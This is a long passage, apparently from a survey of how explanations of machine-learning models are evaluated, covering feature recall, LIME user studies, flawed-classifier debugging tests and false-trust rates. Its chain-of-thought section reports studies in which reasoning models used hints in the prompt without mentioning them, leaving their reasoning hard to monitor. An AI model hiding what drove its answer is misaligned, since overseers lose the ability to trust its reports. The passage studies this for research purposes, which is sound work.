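| −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The best possible classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 75% of the time, because a value of 0 could mean either label. One that uses only $x_2$ is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that computes $x_1-x_2$ is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so an explainer that reports weights assigns the two features equal importance.

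*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, $x_1$ is the only gold feature. An explanation that names both features has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, and one that names only $x_1$ scores 100% on both. But if the gold features are those that determine the model's output, $x_2$ is also gold, because changing it from −1 to +1 in the second row flips the output from +1 to −1. An explanation that names both features then scores 100% on both measures, and one that names only $x_1$ has a recall of 50%.

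Deletion tests agree with the second definition. Wilming and colleagues show that removing a suppressor from the optimal model increases its error, so these tests also rate the suppressor as important. An older method, called a pattern, agrees with the first definition because it scores each feature by its covariance with the output, which in this example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the practical case for leaving suppressors out. Changing a suppressor in the real world does not change the outcome, so someone who acts on an explanation that highlights one will waste their effort. An explainer that highlights both suppressors and genuine clues also doesn't help someone looking for shortcuts, because it cannot show which of them is tied to the label. The watermark that appeared on half of all cat and dog images may also have been a suppressor,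 since a good network might use it to work out what the fur underneath looks like.

The critics are right that people misread these explanations, but their definition is about the data, while feature recall is about which features the model used. The model in the table uses $x_2$. A report of recall should therefore state which definition its gold set follows, because a change that improves an explainer under one definition can make it worse under the other. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) turns the weights of a local linear model, such as LIME's, into something like a pattern. This method gave fewer false positives than competing methods on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of images in which the gold features are small block shapes and some of the backgrounds contain suppressors. A perfect version of this correction,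 applied to the model in the table, would cut recall of the features used from 100% to 50%.

### Words that people mark

An easier way to get a gold set is to ask people to mark the words that justify the label, which researchers call human rationales. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ERASER, a benchmark that supplies these rationales for several language tasks, and notes that explainers with good scores on automatic tests often fail to find the words that people marked. The explainers may be at fault, or the model may equally well rely on different words than people do.

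Most people would mark "sucks" in the "Pretty much sucks" review, but LIME traced the positive label to "funny" and "moment". An explanation consisting of those two words would have zero recall against the human marks, even though it would be more faithful to the classifier than an explanation consisting of "sucks".

The problem is easy to see with two copies of the film-review classifier, one trained with planted actors and one without. Readers mark the same words in a review whichever copy classifies it, and few would mark the actor's name. Faithful explanations of the two copies must differ, because the copy trained with planted actors changes its answer when the name changes, so no explainer can match the human marks for both copies and be faithful to both.

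Recall against human rationales therefore measures plausibility, which is useful, for instance, when choosing highlights to speed up people's labelling. But Zhou and colleagues are right that good agreement with people is no evidence of faithfulness. Poor agreement is also no evidence against it.

### Hints in a language model's prompt

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, looks like an explanation. Researchers test it with a planted feature too, but they put the feature in the prompt, so they don't need to train a model.

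*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint in front, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, where D is a random option other than the model's first answer. Only questions on which the model switches to D count, because the switch is evidence that it used the hint. The score is the share of these answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. This is feature recall with one gold feature, so each answer scores 0 or 1.

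The switch is weaker evidence than the controls for planted words, because models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose that 100 answers out of 1,000 switch to the hinted option, and that 20 would also switch to it if the researcher asked again without a hint. About 20 of the switches then have nothing to do with the hint. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it mattered would score about 80%, and a researcher who skipped the second run would call the other 20% unfaithful.

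Padding can inflate recall here too. A model that mentions the professor every time, including the 900 times it ignores the advice, scores 100%. Counting mentions in the answers the model didn't switch would reveal the padding. The score can also depend on whether the researcher searches the full reasoning or only the final answer shown to the user.

The test predates today's reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits Turpin and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models rationalise answers that come from superficial cues in the prompt. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they often used hints without mentioning them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three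 reasoning models described the cues much more reliably than ordinary models did. The two 2025 findings are compatible, since reasoning models can mention cues more often than ordinary models and still often leave them out.

The type of hint may matter more than the type of model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so an average over both would depend almost entirely on the proportion of each. *Lie to Me* also notes that Chua and Evans used only hints that invite the model to agree with someone, on a single set of questions. A mention rate is hard to interpret without a description of the hints, just as a recall figure is hard to interpret without the text length.

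*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the score because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The professor's remark might lead a model to consider option D first, and the model might then choose D because of an argument it finds for it. The written argument would be accurate but incomplete, and it would score zero. The score can also be too high, since a search for the word "professor" counts a passing mention that had no effect on the reasoning.

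The objection is sound if the score is meant to measure faithfulness as a whole. But someone who reads the reasoning to find out what influences the model needs to know about the professor, and an accurate account of everything else doesn't make up for that omission. *Lie to Me* describes work that treats this as a separate property, monitorability, and reports that reasoning can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor. The mention rate measures monitorability better than it measures faithfulness as a whole.

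## Can explanations expose a flawed model?

A reader can see an explanation that correctly names a planted feature and still be willing to use the model. To test for this, researchers build a classifier with a serious flaw, show people explanations of its outputs, and ask whether they trust the model as a whole, rather than a single output. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may label every test example correctly and fail only when the shortcut disappears, so looking for wrong answers may not be enough to reveal the flaw.

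Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind when they introduced LIME, some with simulated users and some with people.

### Simulated users

The simulation used the same book and DVD reviews as the recall test. In each run, the researchers picked 25% of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy, as "Posting" was for the newsgroup classifier. They then deleted these words from each test review and ran the classifier again. The original prediction counted as untrustworthy if the label changed and trustworthy if it stayed the same.

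A simulated user is a rule that accepts or rejects each prediction based on its explanation. With LIME or Parzen, the rule removes the untrustworthy words from the linear approximation and rejects the prediction if the predicted class changes. Suppose LIME's fit for a positive review has a baseline of 0.30 and gives "superb" a weight of 0.35 and "disc" a weight of 0.10. The total is 0.75. If "disc" is untrustworthy, the total falls to 0.65, the predicted class is still positive, and the user accepts the prediction. If "superb" is untrustworthy, the total falls to 0.40, the predicted class becomes negative, and the user rejects the prediction. With greedy deletion or random words, the user rejects a prediction whenever its explanation contains any untrustworthy word, so they would reject this one in both cases.

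The table gives the F1 score for trustworthy predictions, in percent, averaged over 100 runs. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy, and recall is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user accepted. Nearest neighbours labels a review by its most similar training reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) used here separates the classes with a curved boundary.

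| Reviews and classifier | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, SVM | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
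| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, SVM | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

Much of LIME's large lead over the random and greedy explainers probably comes from the decision rules. Ten random words have only a 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% chance of including no untrustworthy word, so a user shown them rejects about 94% of predictions, whether or not the predictions are trustworthy. This alone would hold F1 to about 11%, not far from the 14 to 15% in the table. The same rule favors short explanations, whatever words they contain. An explanation of three random words would pass 42% of the time. If 90% of predictions were trustworthy, its F1 would be 57%, about as good as greedy deletion's best result.

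Ribeiro and colleagues justify the harsher rule by saying that the random and greedy explainers don't show how much each word contributes. This is true of the random explainer, but greedy deletion has to estimate each word's contribution to choose which word to delete next, so it could have supplied weights too. The comparison between LIME and Parzen is fairer because their users follow the same rule. LIME's lead over Parzen ranges from 1.9 points on the random forests to 12.6 on logistic regression for books.

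Even LIME's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions were trustworthy. Suppose 90 out of 100 were. A user who accepts all 100 would have an F1 of 94.7%, while one who rejects all ten bad predictions and mistakenly rejects five good ones would have an F1 of 97.1%. The scores differ by less than three points even though the first user catches none of the bad predictions and the second catches them all, so the table should include a row for a user who accepts everything.

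Unlike people, the simulated users recognise every untrustworthy word and never make a mistake in the subtraction. Their rule closely follows the definition of an untrustworthy prediction, with LIME's linear fit in place of the classifier. The simulation therefore tests faithfulness, that is, whether the fit predicts what happens when words are removed. It complements recall, which does not account for the size of the weights, but it gives no evidence about how people behave.

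Another simulation tested whether explanations could help a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could use it to improve its accuracy. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. The researchers trained pairs of small random forests until they found two whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user looked at explanations of some validation reviews, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

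Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than greedy deletion did, and Parzen was only slightly better than guessing. LIME did best with submodular pick, which selects reviews whose explanations together cover as many of the widely important words as possible. Submodular pick's advantage over random selection was greatest when the user saw only a few reviews.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

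The first test with people again used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier learned from the original posts, including headers, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the words that do not generalise. To see which would work better outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
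|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or greedy deletion, and the posts were chosen at random or by submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

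People were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with greedy deletion, and better with submodular pick than with random posts. Most said they decided by which classifier used more meaningful words. They therefore chose the classifier with the more plausible explanations, which in this case was also the better one. They might have wrongly chosen a classifier that used sensible-looking words badly.

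The forced choice also made the task easier. A participant who knows that one of two classifiers is better only has to compare them, while an engineer with a single classifier has to decide whether "Posting" is reason enough to reject it. The cleaned classifier was wrong on 31% of the new pages, and the experiment did not test whether people would have noticed this from its explanations.

Crowd workers could also use explanations to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words to delete, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then did the same for each of those classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting ones, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. With submodular pick, each sequence of three people deleted an average of 200 words in about 11 minutes, and accuracy on the web pages improved substantially. The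 experiment had no group that marked words from a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary. Such a group might also have deleted "Posting" and "Host", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

### Huskies and wolves

In the most famous of these experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

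Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image regions behind each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

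| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is too large to attribute to chance. The fall in trust is less certain, because the totals do not show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven stopped trusting the classifier and nobody started, the probability of a change this lopsided is 1.6%, assuming switches in both directions are equally likely. If all ten who had trusted it stopped and three others started, the probability is 9%.

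A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. Every student answered the questions twice about the same photographs, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, as twelve had on the first. Repeating a question after showing students new material can also suggest that their first answer was wrong. A second group that saw the same photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much the answers change without them.

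The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison. If 20 of 27 students had trusted a classifier that really did recognise wolves, and only 13 still trusted it after seeing LIME's explanations, trust would have fallen by seven students for both classifiers. The explanations would have made people suspicious without helping them tell good classifiers from bad ones. A useful explanation should lower trust in the flawed model more than in the sound one. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can help trained people notice a shortcut, but weak evidence that it leads them to trust the right models.

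*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later, better-controlled test with a biased husky and wolf classifier. One group saw explanations while learning about the classifier, and another saw none. A third saw a map, unrelated to the classifier, of what stands out visually in the image. This third group controls for the possibility that any coloured overlay might make people pay closer attention. *Sparks of Explainability* notes that the original husky study had no such control. Each participant was in only one group, which avoids the problem of asking the same person twice.

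### Broken dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, added the missing comparison with a sound model. They asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

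One classifier was sound, and another was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The researchers broke two more by training one on random labels and resetting the last layer of the other. In a fifth condition, the sound classifier labeled breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants rejected the classifier trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They rejected the classifier with the reset layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. Someone who knows the breeds can spot wrong predictions without an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know little about.

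The classifier that relied on backgrounds was the main test of the maps, because participants saw it applied to photographs with the same backgrounds, where its shortcut still worked. The average ratings depended heavily on the attribution method. One method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Attribution method | Sound classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds | Difference |
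|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People clearly preferred the sound classifier with two of the explanation methods, but rated the flawed one slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. Testing Integrated Gradients on the flawed classifier alone would have produced a middling rating, without showing that the sound classifier was rated no higher.

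For all three methods, most participants said the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people may not make reliable decisions even when an attribution method can reveal a shortcut. This fits their separate measurements on a classifier of birds and dogs, where the attribution methods assigned importance to a planted background.

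However, every participant saw attribution maps, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the classifiers without them. The photographs also differed, and a series of pugs on the same highway may have made some participants suspicious even without the maps.

Some maps could not have revealed a bug to anyone. When the researchers gradually reset a network's weights, starting from its final layers, the maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals. In another test, they mislabeled 10% of the training images. They then compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with its wrong label. For every method, the two maps were similar, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

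### Flaws that people do not expect

Participants could have guessed the flaw from the husky photographs and the odd dog backgrounds, but a real engineer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three artificial signals: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background. They planted each signal in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

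They called a network flawed if adding the signal to an image of another class made it predict the planted class more than 85% of the time. For a sound network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time for every signal. They then compared attribution maps using a visual similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

On dog photographs with the tag, a flawed network's gradient map scored 0.71 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, while a sound network's map scored 0.76. A person who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't tell whether the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35, even on the flawed networks.

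An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, gradient maps from flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.42 for dogs and 0.37 for hands. These scores are low, so the maps differed, but maps from two sound networks trained from different random starting points would probably differ somewhat too. The maps also cannot highlight the tag, because it is not in these images.

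The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using dog classifiers. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. This time a control group saw only the predictions. The other groups saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

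| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only with a warning. They are right by their criterion, which is whether people reject the flawed classifier, because a median rating of 3 is neutral. An undecided tester also offers little protection against a bad medical classifier.

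The results look a little better for explanations when judged by whether they lower trust selectively. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both classifiers a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed classifier a point lower than the sound one. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally, which would have looked like a success if the study had tested only the flawed one. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a one-point gap is not strong evidence, because the warned control group rated the flawed classifier a point higher than the sound one without seeing any explanations.

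*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It scores an explanation method by how much the method's explanations differ between flawed and sound models. This can show that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but an engineer usually has only one model and can't make the comparison. A person may also be unable to make sense of a difference that a calculation can detect.

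### Newer tests

More recent experiments suggest that some explanations lead people to favour a flawed model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people judged an image-recognising AI from explanations based on concepts, some of which represented the background of a scene inadequately. Participants seemed indifferent to overfitting, in which a model learns irrelevant details of its training images, and they even judged shortcut learning favourably. This is possibly because people are used to explanations from other people, who often keep irrelevant details constant to make the important difference stand out. An unchanging background may then look like part of a good explanation when it is a sign of a shortcut. The paper calls this idea highly speculative.

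*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examined material that makes an explanation more persuasive without revealing the model's flaw. Crowd workers saw a biased model's decisions about bar exam candidates. The baseline group received basic information about the model, the candidate's profile and the decision, and another group also received statistics on the model's accuracy. Such statistics can be correct without showing whether the model discriminates by race or gender. As the title indicates, the extra material increased unjustified support for the model. An explanation can therefore fail this kind of test because of the material presented with the highlighted features, even if those features are correct.

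Software can also look for shortcuts without a person having to spot them. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for surface cues associated with a label, then examines texts that contain the cue but have a different true label. If the classifier relies on the cue, it should predict the associated label too often on these texts. Suppose an actor's name is associated with positive reviews, and the classifier mislabels as positive 30% of the negative reviews that contain the name (60 of 200) but only 10% of those that don't (100 of 1,000). A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Other words that tend to appear with the name could still be responsible, so *UNMASK* uses this check only as a screen before testing cues on edited texts.

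The same check on the husky classifier would need photographs of huskies in snow. The training set had none, but the ten photographs that the students saw included one, and the classifier called it a wolf. The students who mentioned snow before seeing any explanation may have inferred from that mistake that the classifier relied on it.

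## Trust ratings on outputs known to be wrong

The husky and wolf study asked people whether they trusted a classifier as a whole. In everyday use, people more often decide whether to accept a single output. Tests with known-wrong outputs measure how often people accept those outputs, and whether an explanation raises or lowers that rate.

### How the test works

The researcher runs a model on items with known answers, then picks some outputs that are right and some that are wrong. Participants see each item with the model's output but do not know which outputs are wrong. Some groups also see an explanation, while a control group does not. After each item, participants either rate their trust in the output or decide whether to accept it. All groups should see the same outputs, because some mistakes are more convincing than others.

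The false trust rate is then:

$$\text{false trust rate}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{wrong outputs shown}}$$

People who reject everything have a false trust rate of zero, so the researcher also needs to know how many right outputs they accept. The gap is the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. It is 100 points for someone who makes no mistakes and zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. (The trust coefficient, despite its name, is a ratio of two information transfer rates.)

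Suppose people judge 50 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 40 of the correct outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. The researcher then tries three explanations on similar groups. An alarming explanation makes people reject every output, a persuasive one makes them accept more outputs, both correct and wrong, and a revealing one helps them notice mistakes.

| Explanation | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | False trust rate | Gap (points) | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
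|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 20 | 0.57 | −0.53 |
| Alarming | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Persuasive | 46 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 78% | 14 | 0.60 | −1.05 |
| Revealing | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 60 | 1.64 | 0 |

The alarming explanation has the lowest false trust rate, but people who see it judge only 50 of the 100 outputs correctly, compared with 80 for those who see the revealing explanation.

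### Sensitivity and bias

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from their general readiness to accept outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives a person some amount of evidence that it is correct. That amount follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, centred lower, for wrong ones. The person accepts an output when the amount of evidence exceeds a threshold.

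Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means that the person leans towards accepting, and a positive one means that they lean towards rejecting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr)$$

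*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to advice. $H$ is the share of correct advice that people accept, and $F$, the false trust rate, is the share of incorrect advice that they accept. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

A share of zero, as in the group that rejects everything, would become minus infinity. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so zero out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51. Every row of the table includes this correction.

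The gap can mislead because it can shrink even when people's judgement hardly changes. With the persuasive explanation, it fell from 20 points to 14, while sensitivity stayed almost the same. Nearly all of the change came from the criterion, which fell by about half a standard deviation, so people accepted more right and wrong outputs alike. They were already accepting 80% of right outputs, so that share had less room to rise than the share of wrong outputs did.

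The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which scores explanations in recommender systems, uses a version of sensitivity that does not rely on bell curves. A researcher could count a trust rating of 5 or more out of 7 as acceptance, but a different cut-off would give a different false trust rate. The AUROC needs no cut-off, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

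### Exam answers from a reasoning model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of test on DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

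The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

The two-sided explanations included arguments against correct answers too. For an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The table gives the acceptance rates and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them.

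| Shown with the answer | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap (points) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

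In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw full traces accepted many more right answers than the control group and about as many wrong ones, so their sensitivity was at least as high as with two-sided explanations. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided explanations differed in their effect on the criterion. They left people about as ready to accept answers as before, and had the lowest false trust rate of the five. That is still a good reason to prefer them where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

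Even these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Two-sided explanations lowered the false trust rate by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 14, and widened the gap by about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 20. The study suggests that several kinds of explanation can help, but it is too small to rank them.

The paper also uses "false trust" for a different quantity, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and calls the false trust rate "misjudgment". By that measure, the group without explanations did worst, at 47.3%, and the group with full traces scored 41.9%. The measure depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If people accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones from a model that was wrong only 10% of the time, that share would fall to 7.4%, although they would be no better at catching errors.

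### Used cars and fact-checks

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on used-car prices. The researchers showed 240 people photographs and specifications of 16 cars, along with the language model GPT-5.1's verdict on whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the model was wrong on a quarter of the listings. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

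The false trust rate, or how often people followed wrong verdicts, was 60.0% without explanations and 62.3% with them, a difference well within chance. People followed right verdicts 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them, a difference unlikely to be chance. Sensitivity was low in both groups, at 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected trust in right and wrong verdicts differently.

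Accuracy still rose by about 3 percentage points, because people agreed with the model more often and it was usually right. When a model is right 75% of the time, people who accept 4 percentage points more of both its right and wrong verdicts gain three correct judgements per 100 and lose one. If the model were wrong 75% of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy. People would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict without looking, but the most accurate group in the experiment scored 66.9%. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes.

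Half of the participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When these agreed, participants who saw them overrode 25.0% of wrong overall verdicts, compared with 37.5% for those who did not see them. The agreement was not evidence that the overall verdict was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

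In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found much higher sensitivity in a fact-checking test. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty.

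| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, and sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups. Everyone saw the same four wrong verdicts, so one unusually convincing mistake could change the false trust rate considerably. The results are also harder to compare with the other studies because people could choose to do more research even when they suspected a verdict was right, which would lower acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts.

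Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same result, but it is not an independent replication. Sun co-authored the fact-checking paper, and the thesis reprints it word for word as a chapter.

### Mistakes people would have made anyway

If the false trust rate is 60%, the model misled people less than 60% of the time, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. To find out how many, a researcher needs a group that sees the items but not the outputs.

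In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and four of the 20 labels in each condition were wrong. People who saw no label made the same mistake as GPT-4 more than half the time on the items it got wrong, but made mistakes less than a quarter of the time on the items it got right. GPT-4's errors were therefore concentrated on items that people also found hard.

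| Condition | Tutors, wrong label chosen | Crowd workers, wrong label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No label shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |

*Beyond AI advice* corrects for this baseline when a study has not recorded people's answers before the advice. It divides the change in people's decisions by the largest change the advice could have produced. Crowd workers chose the wrong label 53.6% of the time without help, so wrong advice could raise this by at most 46.4 points. Advice that gave only the label raised it by 21.9 points, or 47% of the maximum. With written reasoning, the share was 56%. For tutors, the share was 30% with the label alone and 48% with written reasoning.

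Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow both wrong and right labels, without significantly improving their accuracy. It seems to have changed how readily they accepted labels more than how well they told right ones from wrong ones. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of label, but GPT-4 chose the highlighted words itself, so this result may not hold for feature attributions like LIME's.

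### When checking is cheap

People may accept a wrong output because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, and some explanations make checking easier. For example, if a model suggests a way out of a maze and its explanation draws the route, people can see whether the line crosses a wall. With only a paragraph about why the route is good, they would have to solve much of the maze themselves to check it.

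Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, when they make checking easy enough to be worth doing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise reports that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites, as an example of research on reliance, a maze-solving study that measured acceptance of wrong predictions.

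The opposite can happen when the explanation is fluent but hard to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and argues that improving the score requires relevant information from outside the model. A route drawn through a maze would be an exception, because people can check it against the maze alone.

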